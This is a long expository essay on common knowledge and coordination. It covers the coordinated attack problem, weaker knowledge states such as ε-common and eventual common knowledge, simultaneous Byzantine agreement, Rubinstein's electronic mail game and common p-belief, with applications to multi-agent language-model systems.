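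*Common knowledge and its limits* (Nagel 2024) defines common knowledge without the hierarchy. In Nagel's model, a group has common knowledge when its members are united in a single state of mind that can only have true contents. They reach this state through symmetrical signals such as eye contact. A failure at level 38 of the hierarchy is therefore not a direct objection to this kind of common knowledge.

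Whoever is right, Roman and Columba should obviously press their buttons. Lederman thinks experience is enough to explain why. When people can all see that an outcome is best for everyone, and have checked that the others are paying attention, they usually do their part. Even common knowledge of the payoffs, the mast and each other's rationality would be consistent with neither player pressing, because pressing alone costs $100.

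The sailboat argument in its original form does not apply to programs that read text. Two programs that read "300" from a file read the same digits, and no series of slightly different appearances leads from 300 to 97. Robots that judge the mast through cameras, however, are in the same position as Roman and Columba. For agents that work with text, the doubts are about whether the other agent has the text, when it got it, and how it interprets it.

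### What a language-model agent knows

A language-model agent's view consists of its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and the text in its context window (all that the model can take in at one time). On the view-based definition, the agent knows whatever follows from that view. An outside observer ascribes this knowledge to the agent, and Halpern and Moses stress that the agent need not be aware of it.

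Suppose two agents have common knowledge of a long contract. One clause sets delivery for thirty days after signature, and an appendix gives the date of signature. The delivery date is also common knowledge, even if neither agent ever connects the two passages and neither could say what the date is. Halpern and Moses consider the extreme case in which each agent's view is the same in every situation, so it cannot tell any situations apart. Even these agents, which could be as simple as thermostats, have common knowledge of every fact that is true throughout the system, including all the theorems of arithmetic.

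Halpern and Moses mention narrower definitions of knowledge, on which a processor knows a fact only if its database contains the fact, or only if the processor could deduce it. For a language-model agent, the practical test is whether it uses the fact when its task requires it. An agent might give the right delivery date when asked but overlook it when drawing up a schedule. It might also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, because its output for a given input is a sample from a probability distribution, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

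The two notions are useful for different questions about a design. Agents that lack common knowledge on the view-based definition can't gain it by reasoning better, because they don't have the necessary information. If they do have common knowledge in this sense, someone still has to check whether they use that information.

### A shared transcript

Many systems let all their agents read one transcript, which resembles shared memory. Shared memory makes every known fact common knowledge only if the agents' views match in every possible situation.

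Two agents can have matching views of a transcript and still lack common knowledge of what it says. Suppose the first line is "hunt the stag today" and 80 messages follow. Each agent's context window holds either the last 50 messages or the last 100, depending on a setting that the other agent cannot see. Both windows hold 100, so both agents have the plan. But neither agent can rule out that the other's window holds only 50 and has dropped it. The plan is therefore shared knowledge only to depth 1, even though both agents can open a file that contains it in full.

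Condensing old messages causes a similar problem. Halpern and Moses distinguish a view that contains an agent's complete history from one that contains only its present state. An agent with the second kind of view forgets, in that it can no longer distinguish different histories that lead to the same state. When each agent replaces old messages with its own summary, A may not know what B's summary has left out. All the other agents have the same doubt about one that joins late and gets only a summary.

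Reading the file at different times also prevents common knowledge. If an operator changes the plan at noon and each agent checks the file when it has time, A cannot tell whether B has seen the change. If the agents add lines to the file to confirm that they have seen it, they are in the same position as the two generals.

A program that runs the agents in rounds can give them common knowledge of a text. It puts the same text into every agent's context window and starts the round only when all the windows are ready. If it does so in every possible run, the text is common knowledge in a model that counts time in rounds. On the view-based definition, this is true even if the agents don't know about the program's guarantee. To use this common knowledge, they would also need to learn how the rounds work.

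### Copies of one model

Two copies of one model, A and B, have the same weights, so they start with the same facts and habits, much as members of a human community do. As in a community, their shared membership must itself be common knowledge. A can rely on what B learned in training only if A knows that B is a copy, knows that B knows A is one too, and so on.

An agent that sees only its partner's messages usually cannot tell whether the partner is a copy of itself, an older version, a version with further training, another company's model or a person. If A and B are copies but each thinks the other might not be, each also considers it possible that the other lacks the convention they both learned. They therefore don't have common knowledge that they share it.

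The operator can remove this doubt through the prompt, the text that sets up an agent's task. Suppose both prompts contain the sentence "you and your partner are copies of one model, and both of you have this prompt", and operators use this sentence only when it is true. Then neither agent can have the prompt unless the other has it too. If both start in the same round, the contents of the prompt are common knowledge at once, for the same reason that a public event is. But if in some possible run an operator mistakenly gives the sentence to only one agent, an agent that reads it can no longer be sure that its partner has it.

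An agent cannot infer what information another agent currently has from the fact that they are copies of the same model, because one may have read a file that the other has not. Even with identical information, copies that sample their outputs can choose differently. If the operator turns off sampling and the computation repeats exactly, two copies with identical inputs will act alike, but this is not evidence of common knowledge, because they would do so even if neither knew that the other existed.

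### A protocol fixed in advance

The rules of a protocol can be common knowledge from the start, but only if every agent uses the same version in every possible run. If some agents in a network may still be on version 1, two agents on version 2 do not have common knowledge of version 2's rules, because neither can rule out that the other is still on version 1.

Replacing an old rule is therefore harder than starting with a new one. Halpern and Moses call the task of making a fact common knowledge "fact publication", and their example is introducing a new communication convention in a computer network. If the designers announce the change in messages that may be lost or late, the impossibility theorems apply to the announcement.

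Language-model agents add a problem of interpretation. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov observe that these agents exchange ordinary sentences, which may not have the expected form, and that meanings can drift over several rounds without an obvious error in any one round. If every agent's prompt contains the same instruction in every possible run, the wording of that instruction is common knowledge. But the agents may still interpret it differently or disobey it in some runs. Software that rejects badly formed messages can guarantee the format of the messages it accepts, but not their meaning.

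These are practical worries. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who analysed more than 1,600 records of multi-agent systems built with seven frameworks and traced 79% of the failures to problems of specification and coordination. In some of these failures, agents had different views of the current state. The figure covers many kinds of coordination problems, so it does not measure how often a lack of common knowledge caused them.

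### Replacing knowledge with probability

Some critics would give up the concept of common knowledge because even a small doubt undermines every one of these sources. If φ is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, and the critics take this knowledge to require absolute certainty. But nobody is absolutely certain that a message arrived or that a partner was listening. They conclude that common knowledge never occurs and that talk of it makes coordination look harder than it is.

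These critics propose replacing "knows" with "believes with probability at least p" at every level. The resulting state, common p-belief, can hold despite doubts of up to 1 − p. If 99 messengers in 100 get through, a general can send word that he will attack at noon and then do so, and the other has good reason to join him, provided that victory is worth the small risk of a lost message. The generals can coordinate this way without a public event or a chain of confirmations.

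One objection is that this changes the problem, because the generals wanted a guarantee. A plan that usually works does not solve the coordinated attack problem, just as a program that correctly predicts for most programs whether they will stop does not solve the halting problem, which asks for a method that is always right. The critics accept this point for the design of algorithms, but they object when people conclude that rational generals would not attack.

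Others reply that hardly anyone uses the term literally. When people say that a newsletter creates common knowledge, they mean that more readers now know something and expect others to know it. The critics answer that newcomers do take the term literally and conclude that they can't coordinate without a costly public event.

The argument from certainty also depends on which situations count as possible. On the view-based definition, an agent knows a fact relative to a set of possible runs, which the model's designer chooses. If the set includes every conceivable fault, agents know very little and have almost no common knowledge. If the designer leaves out an undetected storage error, for example, the agents can have common knowledge in the model, and conclusions drawn from the model hold for the real system as long as no such error occurs. Engineers routinely accept such assumptions, so they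 can keep using the concept despite the critics' argument, though the argument is a reason to state what the model leaves out.

Lederman doubts that common p-belief, the probabilistic replacement for common knowledge, is better supported. The results that theorists cite in its favour assume a good deal of common certainty, for instance about the payoffs and everyone's rationality. But a version of the sailboat argument also applies to common certainty. If common certainty is as rare as he thinks, an argument for common p-belief cannot depend on it, and he knew of no convincing argument that didn't.

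## Which kinds of joint action require common knowledge

Doubts about whether agents ever have common knowledge matter only for tasks that require it, such as the generals' attack. Halpern and Moses prove (Proposition 4) that generals who follow a correct protocol have common knowledge of their attack whenever they attack. Unreliable messengers cannot give them this knowledge, so they never attack. But the proof relies on the requirements that the attack be simultaneous and never go wrong. Many other joint tasks are less demanding and need only weaker states of knowledge.

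### Why a simultaneous attack needs common knowledge

Let ψ be the fact that both generals are attacking now. The proof has two premises:

- Each general's action depends only on his view, which here is his complete history, including the readings of his clock. A general who attacks in one situation therefore attacks in every situation that he cannot distinguish from it.
- The protocol is correct: in every possible run, the generals attack at the same moment or not at all.

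Suppose both generals are attacking, and take any situation that A cannot distinguish from the actual one. By the first premise, A is attacking there too. By the second, so is B. So ψ is true in every situation that A cannot rule out, which means that A knows ψ. The same goes for B. Whenever ψ is true, then, everyone knows it:

ψ ⇒ Eψ

This holds in every situation of every run, including those the generals consider possible. Since they know ψ, it is true in all the situations they consider possible, and so Eψ is true in them too. The generals therefore also know Eψ, which gives E²ψ. Repeating the step gives every further level, so ψ is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses call the general form of this step the induction rule: if a fact always implies that everyone knows it, then it always implies that it is common knowledge.

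The first premise allows random choices. If a general tosses a coin to decide, Halpern and Moses count the result as part of his history. A language-model agent that samples its output also satisfies the premise, as long as its view includes the result. The second premise is harder to satisfy. If A attacks alone in even one possible run that it cannot distinguish from the actual run, then A does not know that both are attacking, and the proof fails at its first step.

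Fagin and colleagues add the converse, that if each agent acts exactly when it knows that some fact is common knowledge, they all act simultaneously, because none of them can know this before the others do. Common knowledge is therefore necessary and sufficient for choosing a shared moment to act.

The generals cannot coordinate even when common knowledge requires only finitely many levels. Fagin and colleagues cite Fischer and Immerman's result that if each agent has only finitely many possible states, common knowledge is the same as E^k for some large enough k. Generals with finite memories need only that level, but they cannot reach it through their messengers.

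### The Halpern–Moses paradox

These results seem to contradict everyday experience. Coordination and agreement require common knowledge, and practical systems cannot attain it because their timing is never exact. Yet computers on a network agree on joint actions all the time, and people feel they have common knowledge after a public announcement. Halpern and Moses raised the problem themselves, and economists later named it after them.

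Halpern and Moses argue that only very strict kinds of coordination require common knowledge. Two people who agree to meet for lunch, for example, do not have to arrive in the same microsecond. For looser tasks like this, Halpern and Moses replace E in the equation that defines common knowledge, X = E(φ and X), with a weaker condition.

### Acting within a fixed interval

Suppose a broadcast channel delivers every message to all the agents within ε seconds of one another. An agent that receives a message knows that all the others receive it within ε seconds of the same time, and that they know this too. Halpern and Moses write E^εφ if some interval of length ε contains the present moment and each agent knows φ at some time in that interval. The matching state, ε-common knowledge, is the greatest fixed point of

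X = E^ε(φ and X)

R2 and D2, whose messages take either no time or exactly ε seconds, never gain common knowledge that R2 has sent a message. But they have ε-common knowledge of this as soon as R2 sends the message. If the generals' messenger always took either no time or exactly ε seconds, A could send "attack" and attack at once, and B could attack when the message arrived. They would always attack within ε seconds of each other, which may be good enough if ε is small.

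Unlike ordinary common knowledge, this state can hold for contradictory statements. If a lamp goes out halfway through the interval, everyone may know during the first half that it is on and during the second half that it is off, so E^ε can hold for both "the lamp is on" and "the lamp is off". The notion works better for facts that stay true, such as that R2 has sent a message.

The agents need a limit on how long messages can take. Halpern and Moses prove that messages with unbounded delays cannot create ε-common knowledge, however large ε is.

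### Acting at some time

Some tasks need no deadline. If one office closes an account, it may be enough for every other office to close it eventually. Halpern and Moses define eventual common knowledge for such tasks by replacing E with "each agent knows φ at some time during the run". A channel that guarantees delivery can create this state, even with no limit on the delay. A can attack and send B a message, and B will attack when the message arrives.

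The fixed-point definition and the endless list of levels are equivalent for ordinary common knowledge, but not for eventual common knowledge. Suppose every messenger happens to get through and the generals keep sending confirmations forever. For every k, the generals eventually reach E^k of the fact that A wants to attack, so every item on the list "eventually everyone knows that eventually everyone knows …" is true from the start. But they never have eventual common knowledge of that fact, because the messengers might have failed.

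If messages can be lost, no protocol can guarantee even that both generals eventually attack. Suppose that under some protocol, whenever one general attacks, the other eventually does too, and that in some run they do attack. As in the proof for a simultaneous attack, the last message to arrive before both have attacked is unnecessary. Its sender would attack even if it had been lost, and the other general would then have to attack eventually too. Removing the messages one by one leads to a run in which the generals attack although no message ever arrives, which the problem's assumptions rule out. The argument does not apply to a slow but reliable channel, where every message eventually arrives.

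It also does not apply when silence is the signal to act. In an example from Halpern and Moses, R2 and D2 have perfectly synchronized clocks, and each sends "OK" at every tick as long as all the other's messages have arrived on time. If D2 misses a message, it stops sending, and R2 notices by the next tick. With ε equal to one tick, the failure is ε-common knowledge. Two machines could use this protocol to guarantee that they shut down within one tick of each other after a message is lost or late, but they could not use the same channel to guarantee a joint action that must wait for a message.

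### Acting at a set time on one's own clock

Agents often rely on clocks that disagree slightly. Suppose R2's messages take at most one second, and its clock and D2's differ by at most two seconds. At 12:00:00 on its own clock, R2 sends D2 a message containing this time and a guarantee of arrival by 12:00:03 on both clocks. When its own clock shows 12:00:03, each processor knows that R2 has sent the message. Each also knows that the other knows this when the other's clock shows 12:00:03, and so on.

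Halpern and Moses call this timestamped common knowledge. They obtain it by replacing E with "everyone knows φ at time T on their own clock". What it is worth depends on the clocks:

- If the clocks always agree, it is the same as ordinary common knowledge at time T.
- If they always differ by at most ε, it implies ε-common knowledge, so R2 and D2 can act within two seconds of each other.
- If every clock is merely certain to show T at some time, it implies eventual common knowledge.

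The "clock" can also be a count of rounds. Suppose a program runs several agents in rounds, and a round can end at different moments for different agents. The agents can still have timestamped common knowledge, with "the end of round 5" as the timestamp. They can safely base their next moves on it as long as no message sent in one round arrives in another.

### Acting in a fixed order

Other tasks require agents to act in a set order. Suppose a request for heat should make a valve open and then a burner light, and the burner must never light first. The burner can light safely only if it knows that the valve has opened, and the valve opens only if it knows of the request. So the burner must know that the valve knows of the request. *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* (Ben-Zvi and Moses, 2012) shows that, in general, the last agent to act must know that the one before it knows, and so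 on back to the first, which must know that the triggering event has occurred. This nested knowledge has only as many levels as there are agents in the sequence.

In a system without clocks, nested knowledge requires a chain of messages that passes through the agents in the order they act. The valve must receive word of the request and then send a message to the burner, directly or through other agents.

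With clocks and known limits on message delay, one device can act after another without receiving a message from it. Suppose a controller receives the request at noon and immediately tells both devices, and the valve opens as soon as it gets the message. The message takes up to three minutes to reach the valve and up to one minute to reach the burner. If the burner's copy says "sent at noon", the burner can light just after 12:03 without a message from the valve. *The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* (2013) uses the term "centipede" for such a combination of message chains and time guarantees, and shows that with clocks and delay limits every solution to an ordering task contains one.

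The controller's messages could also make both devices act at exactly 12:03. If both messages give the time of sending and the devices share a perfect clock, the request becomes common knowledge between them at 12:03. Ben-Zvi and Moses call the required pattern a broom. In a broom, guarantees from a single agent at a single time must reach every participant before the deadline, whereas in a centipede the guarantees can come from several points along a chain.

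Small changes to a task can change the knowledge it requires. If B must act at least ten minutes after A, nested knowledge is enough. If B must act exactly ten minutes after A, the two need a form of common knowledge that refers to both times. If A acts at noon, A must know then that B will know at 12:10 that A knew at noon, and so on without end. Simultaneous action is the special case in which the gap is zero.

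The time limits can also differ from agent to agent. In an example from *Timely Common Knowledge* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2013), one robot washes the left side of a car in four minutes and another washes the right side in six. A third robot must start drying the car after both have finished, but no more than five minutes after the first one finishes. The left-hand robot may therefore start at most three minutes before the right-hand one and at most seven minutes after it. Because each robot needs different assurances about the others, no single fact describes what they must all know. The paper instead defines one condition for each robot, in a system of equations where each condition refers to the others. If every robot starts as soon as its condition holds, they finish the car as early as possible.

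The main tasks and states match up as follows:

| Task | State of knowledge | Conditions that can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| All act at the same moment | Common knowledge | Dated messages, a known limit on delay and one shared clock |
| All act within ε of one another | ε-common knowledge | Delivery to everyone within ε of one another |
| If one acts, all act at some time | Eventual common knowledge | Certain delivery, with any delay |
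| All act at time T on their own clocks | Timestamped common knowledge | Known limits on delay and on the difference between clocks |
| Agents act in a fixed order | Nested knowledge, to a finite depth | A chain of messages through the agents in that order |

*Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026) adds another task to the list. In it, scientists are not allowed to communicate and can change their verdicts on a hypothesis only a limited number of times. They must all end up with the same verdict, and it must not be a false positive. The state of knowledge that corresponds to this task is called "common inductive knowledge".

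### Simultaneous agreement when agents can crash

In other systems, agents need full common knowledge and can get it. Suppose messages are reliable and the agents work in synchronized rounds, but some agents may crash. In simultaneous Byzantine agreement, each agent starts with a preferred value and may decide once. If a nonfaulty agent decides on a value, all nonfaulty agents must decide on it in the same round, and at least one agent must have preferred it at the start. Van der Meyden (2025), in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, mentions using it to release stock market information fairly and to coordinate the devices that move the parts of an aircraft.

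An agent that crashes during a round may have sent its message to only some of the others, and it sends nothing in later rounds. If at most t agents crash, a simple protocol solves the problem in t + 1 rounds. In each round, every agent passes on every preference it knows of. After round t + 1, the remaining agents all apply the same rule to their lists, such as "attack if anyone wanted to".

This works because at most t agents crash, so there is at least one of the t + 1 rounds in which nobody crashes. After that round, all the remaining agents have the same list, and their lists stay the same from then on. Since this happens in every possible run, the contents of the list are common knowledge among the remaining agents at the end of round t + 1.

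It may seem wasteful to wait that long when nobody has crashed. Take three agents, A, B and C, of whom at most one can crash. All three want to attack, and the first round goes perfectly, so each knows what the others want. The following chain shows why they cannot yet decide:

1. A cannot rule out that B crashed after its message to A and before its message to C.
2. In that case C has heard nothing from B, so C cannot rule out that B was against attacking and told only A.
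3. In that case A has heard B's "no", but cannot rule out that B told C as well and that nobody crashed.

The first three steps of the chain lead from a run where all three agents want to attack to one where B does not. Three similar steps change C's preference, and three more change A's, so after nine steps the chain reaches a run where nobody wants to attack. It is therefore not common knowledge after one round that anyone wants to attack, and the agents need a second round. Halpern cites Dolev and Strong's general result from 1982 that simultaneous agreement takes t + 1 rounds in runs without failures.

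Dwork and Moses explained this number in 1990. As Halpern reports, they showed that common knowledge among the nonfaulty agents is necessary and sufficient for simultaneous agreement, and used this to design a protocol that always decides as early as possible. Their analysis also shows that crashes can make agreement faster. If up to three agents can crash and none do, the agents need four rounds. But if three agents are silent from the start, the others can all see that no more crashes are possible, so the second round must pass without a new crash, and they can decide at the end of it.

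*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) describes how the protocol counts wasted failures. A round is clean if no agent discovers a new failure in it, and a failure is wasted if it was not needed to delay a clean round. One crash per round is enough to delay a clean round, so if three agents crash in the first round, two of those failures are wasted. With W wasted failures, the agents can decide after t + 1 − W rounds, which here is 4 − 2 = 2. They can decide only when they have common knowledge that a clean round has occurred.

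An agent may not know whether it is faulty, so "common knowledge among the nonfaulty agents" needs a careful definition. Later work therefore uses a conditional form of belief, in which each agent knows that if it is nonfaulty, then φ holds. Authors also differ on whether the group includes an agent that is still working but will crash later. Van der Meyden shows that this choice changes neither the task nor the condition for deciding.

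Deciding as early as possible can take a lot of communication, memory and computation. In the most informative protocols, every round each agent sends everything it has learned, so stored information grows exponentially unless the designers find a way to compress it. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (2025) presents a protocol that sends and computes less than Dwork and Moses's and decides at most one round later. If faulty agents can fail to send or receive individual messages instead of just crashing, an optimal protocol has to solve NP-hard problems in every round, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving them.

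### Three ways out of the paradox

Synchronized rounds are an idealization, since no two real machines finish a round at exactly the same time. One way to resolve the Halpern–Moses paradox is to use a coarser model of time that treats the machines as finishing simultaneously, so that the agents do attain common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues accept such a model if the protocol also meets its specification in a more detailed one.

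Halpern and Moses give a related condition, internal knowledge consistency. Agents may act as if they had common knowledge if nothing they ever observe can contradict that assumption. The muddy children, for example, can assume that they all understand their father at the same instant if every view a child could ever have also occurs in some run where they do. No child will then ever find evidence of a delay. The assumption may still be false, and it can cause harm if the result depends on exact timing.

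In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses object to such "as if" reasoning. They cite economics research in which small uncertainties about timing lead to surprising results, and they say it is unclear how far one can rely on the pretence. The test that Fagin and colleagues propose partly answers this objection, but it has to be carried out for each task and requires the detailed model that the coarser one was supposed to replace.

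Weakening the task is a second solution, and it keeps both the definition of common knowledge and the fine measurement of time. But each kind of task then has its own state of knowledge, and theorems about common knowledge do not automatically apply to these states.

Gonczarowski and Moses propose a third solution, the event-based redefinition. They illustrate it with two generals who want to attack a city at sundown if conditions are right. Each needs at least an hour to prepare, and neither wants to prepare for an attack that does not happen. Around noon, general A learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary to general B. The emissary is certain to arrive, but the journey takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, though both can recognize sunrise, noon and sundown.

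If the generals wait for ordinary common knowledge, it will be too late to prepare. B doesn't know exactly when the emissary left, and A doesn't know exactly when he arrives. As with R2 and D2, each further level of knowledge takes more time. The generals have common knowledge only at sundown, when both can see that the day is over and the emissary must have arrived.

Yet the problem has an easy solution. A prepares when sending the emissary, and B prepares when the emissary arrives. If the emissary leaves at 12:30, he arrives between 1:30 and 2:30, which gives B plenty of time.

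The new definition accounts for this by assigning each general his own event, A's sending of the emissary and B's receiving him. Let φ be the fact that A sends good news at some time that day. If φ is true, A knows it when he sends the emissary, and B is certain to receive the emissary and knows φ when he does. Since φ implies that each general knows φ at his own event, it follows by a version of the induction rule that φ is common knowledge between A at the sending and B at the receipt. A sends good news only if conditions are right, so the generals also have common knowledge, in this sense, that conditions are right.

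However, there is no longer a moment at which both generals have common knowledge. When A begins to prepare, B may know nothing about the plan. Gonczarowski and Moses give a more extreme example, in which A must begin an attack by period 49 of a game but A's message takes at least 50 periods to reach B, so A has to commit before B can have heard of the attack. Event-based common knowledge makes this safe because B is certain to get the message in time for B's own, later deadline.

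Simultaneous action still requires ordinary common knowledge under the new definition, so Proposition 4 holds. In the emissary's story, the generals can prepare at different times but must attack simultaneously, and they coordinate the attack by watching the sun.

The second and third solutions are also more similar than they look. Gonczarowski and Moses require that either both events in their pair occur or neither does. Fagin and colleagues use the same condition to define eventual coordination, the task that matches eventual common knowledge. The redefinition also records which events the knowledge belongs to, so it can take account of deadlines. Whether to call the result "common knowledge" is partly a question of terminology, but Gonczarowski and Moses have a substantial argument for the name, because several well-known consequences of common knowledge still follow.

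They also prove that their notion identifies the best strategy in a family of attack games where the generals may learn about the conditions and communicate in many ways, and where a failed attack is infinitely bad. The generals do best if they pass on everything they know and each attacks as soon as there is event-based common knowledge that conditions are good and that both of their events come early enough. An equilibrium with any successful attacks exists only if the generals can attain this common knowledge.

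In one of these games, neither of the necessary messages is a reply to the other. B may or may not join the game in time to help. A sends news of good conditions at the start, and B, if present, sends "I'm alive!" at the same time. If conditions are good, each attacks after receiving the other's message. If a failed attack causes only a finite loss, the generals can accept some risk. For this case, Gonczarowski and Moses replace knowledge in their definition with belief of at least a given probability.

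## Acting together when some risk of failure is acceptable

The two generals want a guarantee that neither will ever attack alone. Agents that can put up with an occasional failure have an easier task, since each only has to be confident enough that the other will act. How confident depends on the payoffs. Suppose joint action pays a, acting alone pays b and the safe option pays c. An agent that gives probability q to its partner's acting gets qa + (1 − q)b on average if it acts too. This is at least as good as c when q is at least

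p* = (c − b)/(a − b)

In the stag hunt, where these payoffs are 10, 0 and 3, the required confidence p* is 0.3. If the payoff for hunting hare is 6 instead of 3, p* rises to 0.6.

In the electronic mail game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, a reliable channel can fail to give the agents either degree of confidence, and confirmations can fail to make them more confident.

### The electronic mail game

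The game is a stag hunt in which the stag is in the forest on only half of all days, and only agent A can see whether it is there. On a day without a stag, hunting it yields a payoff of 0 whatever the other agent does. On a day with one, A's computer automatically sends B's computer a message, and each computer then automatically answers every message it receives. Each message is lost with probability ε, independently of the others, so the exchange eventually stops. Each agent then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and chooses whether to hunt the stag or the hare.

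These payoffs follow a later variant of Rubinstein's game, which *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) traces to Stephen Morris. The variant removes an equilibrium that Rubinstein's original payoffs also allowed, in which both agents take the risky action whatever the messages.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and there is a stag on 100 of 200 days. On 10 of those 100 days, A's first message gets lost. On the other 90, B's computer replies, and 9 of the replies get lost. So on 19 days A has sent one message and received no answer, and B has the message on only 9 of them. Although 90% of first messages arrive, when A hears nothing, it assigns a probability of only 9/19, about 0.47, to its message having arrived.

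In general, an agent's last message can go unanswered because it got lost, which has probability ε, or because it arrived and the reply got lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The agent therefore gives its own message's having been lost the probability

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε)

This is always more than one half. It is also the same after one message as after a million.

Suppose now that a hare pays 6, so that an agent needs a confidence of 0.6 to hunt the stag. The agents can work out what to do as follows:

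1. If A has sent nothing, there is no stag, and A takes the hare.
2. If B has sent nothing, it is on one of 110 days, and 100 of these have no stag. B takes the hare.
3. If A has sent one message, the chance is 0.53 that B has sent nothing and takes the hare, by step 2. Even if B would hunt in the other case, A's confidence is at most 0.47, so A takes the hare.
4. If B has sent one message, the chance is 0.53 that this message got lost. A has then sent only one message and takes the hare, by step 3. So B takes the hare too.

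The same reasoning applies to every higher number of messages. An agent that has sent n messages thinks it more likely than not that the last one was lost, and if it was, the previous step shows that its partner won't hunt the stag. So both agents take the hare however many messages arrive, even if a million deliveries have given them about a million levels of knowledge that the stag is there.

If a hare is worth 3, the reasoning stops at step 3, because 0.47 is more than 0.3. Suppose A hunts whenever there is a stag, and B hunts whenever it has received a message. If there is a stag and A gets no answer, A averages 4.7 from hunting, against 3 for the hare. If A gets an answer, it knows that B will hunt. If B gets a message, it knows that A will hunt. If B gets no message, the probability that there is a stag is only 10/110, so B does better with the hare. Neither agent can gain by changing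 its plan, so this is an equilibrium. The agents catch the stag on 90 of the 100 days when there is one. Both taking the hare every day is also an equilibrium, so the messages make joint action possible but don't ensure it.

Making the channel more reliable hardly moves the boundary between the two cases. An agent that hears nothing back assigns probability (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) to its message having arrived, which approaches one half as ε shrinks but never reaches it. Agents that need a confidence of 0.6 therefore take the hare every day even if only one message in a million gets lost, although they could hunt the stag every day there is one if no message could ever get lost.

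This jump is surprising if, like Rubinstein, one considers a long exchange of messages almost the same as common knowledge. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, also gives the opposite view, that even a tiny ε is very different from zero because it changes which situations the agents can tell apart. When ε is above zero, there is an infinite sequence of possible situations, and no agent can tell all of them apart. When ε is zero, there are only two, "no stag" and "messages forever", and both agents always know which one they are in.

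### Common p-belief

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a different approximation, common p-belief, also in 1989. Rubinstein's agents have knowledge up to some high level, while Monderer and Samet's have belief instead of knowledge, but at every level. Liang calls Rubinstein's approximation "almost-common" knowledge and Monderer and Samet's common "almost-knowledge".

Their definition has three steps:

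- An agent p-believes an event if, given its view, the event has probability at least p.
- An event is p-evident if every agent p-believes it whenever it occurs.
- A fact φ is common p-belief if a p-evident event has occurred, and this event is one that never occurs without every agent's p-believing φ.

A p-evident event X is the probabilistic counterpart of a public event and produces the endless list in much the same way. Whenever X occurs, everyone p-believes φ and gives X itself a probability of at least p. Everyone therefore p-believes that everyone p-believes φ, which is the second level, and repeating the step gives all the others. Monderer and Samet also proved the converse, so the short definition and the endless list are equivalent.

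In the electronic mail game with ε = 0.1, let X be the event that B has received a message. When X occurs, B is certain of it. A is also certain if it has received a reply, and otherwise gives X a probability of 0.47. X is therefore 0.47-evident, and the presence of the stag is common 0.47-belief as soon as the first message arrives.

More messages do not raise this figure. Suppose some event were evident to a higher degree, and take the situation in it with the fewest messages. One agent cannot tell this situation from the one just before it, which lies outside the event, and gives the earlier situation more than half the probability. That agent's confidence in the event is therefore at most 0.47, which contradicts the assumption. This is why the agents can hunt when they need a confidence of 0.3 but not when they need 0.6.

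Depth of knowledge is a poor measure of closeness to common knowledge because it counts only the steps to the bad situation, and the agents' reasoning can cross any finite number of steps if each has enough probability. Common p-belief instead limits the probability of each step. When a p-evident event occurs, every agent assigns a probability of at most 1 − p to its not having occurred, so the reasoning cannot start if p is near 1. Monderer and Samet showed that agents behave in approximately the same way when common p-belief with a high p replaces common knowledge, according to *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2020).

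In *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016) turn this into a rule for a single agent, which acts if it assigns a probability of at least p* to there being common p*-belief that joint action is worthwhile. They prove that the rule is an equilibrium if the agents' initial confidence that joint action is worthwhile is below p* and any news that raises this confidence makes them certain.

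They also give an algorithm for finding the highest p without listing every possible event or going through the levels of belief. It starts with the set of all possible situations and removes those in which some agent has the least confidence in φ or in the remaining set. It repeats this until the agent running it can rule out everything left. The running time grows polynomially with the number of situations, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of things the agents are unsure about.

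In the electronic mail game, the procedure first removes the days without a stag, then the days on which A's first message got lost. The remaining situations together are 0.47-evident. Any attempt to reach a higher value removes them one after another, in the same order as the agents' own reasoning.

### Fewer confirmations

The agents do better in this game without acknowledgements. Suppose again that a hare is worth 6, but B's computer never replies. A now learns nothing from silence, so its confidence that its message arrived stays at 0.9. The event that B has the message is 0.9-evident. A gets 9 on average from hunting the stag, which is more than 6, and B can safely hunt whenever it has the message. The agents catch the stag on 90 of the 100 days, whereas with endless confirmations over the same channel they would never have hunted it.

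Limiting the number of messages also works, but less well. According to Lederman, Rubinstein observed that new equilibria appear if the exchange has a fixed maximum length. The sender of the last permitted message expects no answer, so it remains 90% confident that the message arrived. An agent whose exchange broke off earlier is in the same position as it would be without a limit, and takes the hare. If the agents require a confidence of 0.6 to hunt the stag, they therefore catch it only if every permitted message arrives. The chance of this is 90% with a limit of one message, 81% with a limit of two and 35% with a limit of ten.

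The generals cannot use this solution if they insist that neither may ever attack alone. A system designer who can quantify the harm from a failure has to consider what an agent will infer when an expected confirmation doesn't arrive.

### When part of a group is enough

Some joint actions need only a certain share of a large group to take part. Burrell and Schoenebeck adapt common p-belief to such cases by requiring that at least a fraction μ of the agents, instead of all of them, hold each belief. They apply this to a revolt in which people see only their neighbours.

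In their example, each person on a large grid has four neighbours. There are two equally likely states of the world. In the first, each person is willing to revolt with probability 0.8, and in the second with probability 0.2. A willing person joins if they think there is at least a 0.4 probability that half the population will join. A willing person who sees two willing neighbours knows that three people out of five are willing, and so assigns probability 0.8 to the first state. In that state, about 78% of the population are willing and have at least two willing neighbours. If all such people join, each of them is more than confident enough that half the population will join, though none has seen more than five people, including themselves. Willing people who see fewer willing neighbours stay at home, but in the first state more than half the population still joins.

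### A secret random threshold

These calculations assume that messages are lost independently and at a known rate. Halpern warns that this rate can be very hard to estimate in real networks. A more cautious approach is to look for a protocol that works no matter which messages are lost. No deterministic protocol can do this for the generals, but George Varghese and Nancy Lynch found in 1996 that a randomized one can, if the generals accept a small chance of disagreement.

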